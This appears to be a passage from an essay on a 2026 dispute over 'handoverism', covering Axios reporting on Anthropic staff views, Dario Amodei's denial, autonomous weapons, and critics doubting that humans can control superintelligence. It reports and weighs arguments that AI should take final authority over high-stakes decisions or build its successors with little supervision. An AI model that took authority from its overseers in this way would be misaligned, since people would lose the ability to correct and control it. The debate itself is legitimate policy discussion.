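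Three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) reported on views inside Anthropic in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. She cited people familiar with internal discussions, who said that some employees now agree that people will safely give superintelligent AI authority over them, and that in many cases this would be right. She also quoted Amodei's remark in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake, and included his view that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

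Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", which is close to Estlund's position. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei complained that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favoured automating such tasks in many cases, but thought some uses might have to slow down or stop, including letting AI build its successors without enough human supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its reporting.

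Amodei's denial and the Axios report can both be accurate. The headline referred to "surrendering human free will", but the article attributed a narrower view to people at Anthropic, namely that humanity should give AI some decision-making power. Amodei spoke for himself, so his reply doesn't establish what some of his employees believe. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

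### Where they really disagree

The three executives differ mostly in wording on whether AI should govern. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future "a terrible idea", and Amodei used the same phrase about handing governance to AI, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Their companies all sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. Bentham's Bulldog disagrees with them in substance, since a handoff that met the preconditions would give AI the final say on most high-stakes decisions.

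Amodei and the Pope also disagree about autonomous weapons. Mills reports that Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first. The Pope wants governments to ban such weapons. Amodei's distinction between governing and performing a task does not resolve this disagreement, because choosing whom to kill could be a task that a government assigns.

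The executives have not yet explained how people would stay in control of the systems they are trying to build. Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, so rejecting a handover seems to commit him to limiting what companies build. Amodei would rely on legitimate democratic processes, but Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to replace people with machines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most AI companies reject handover without having a better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all.
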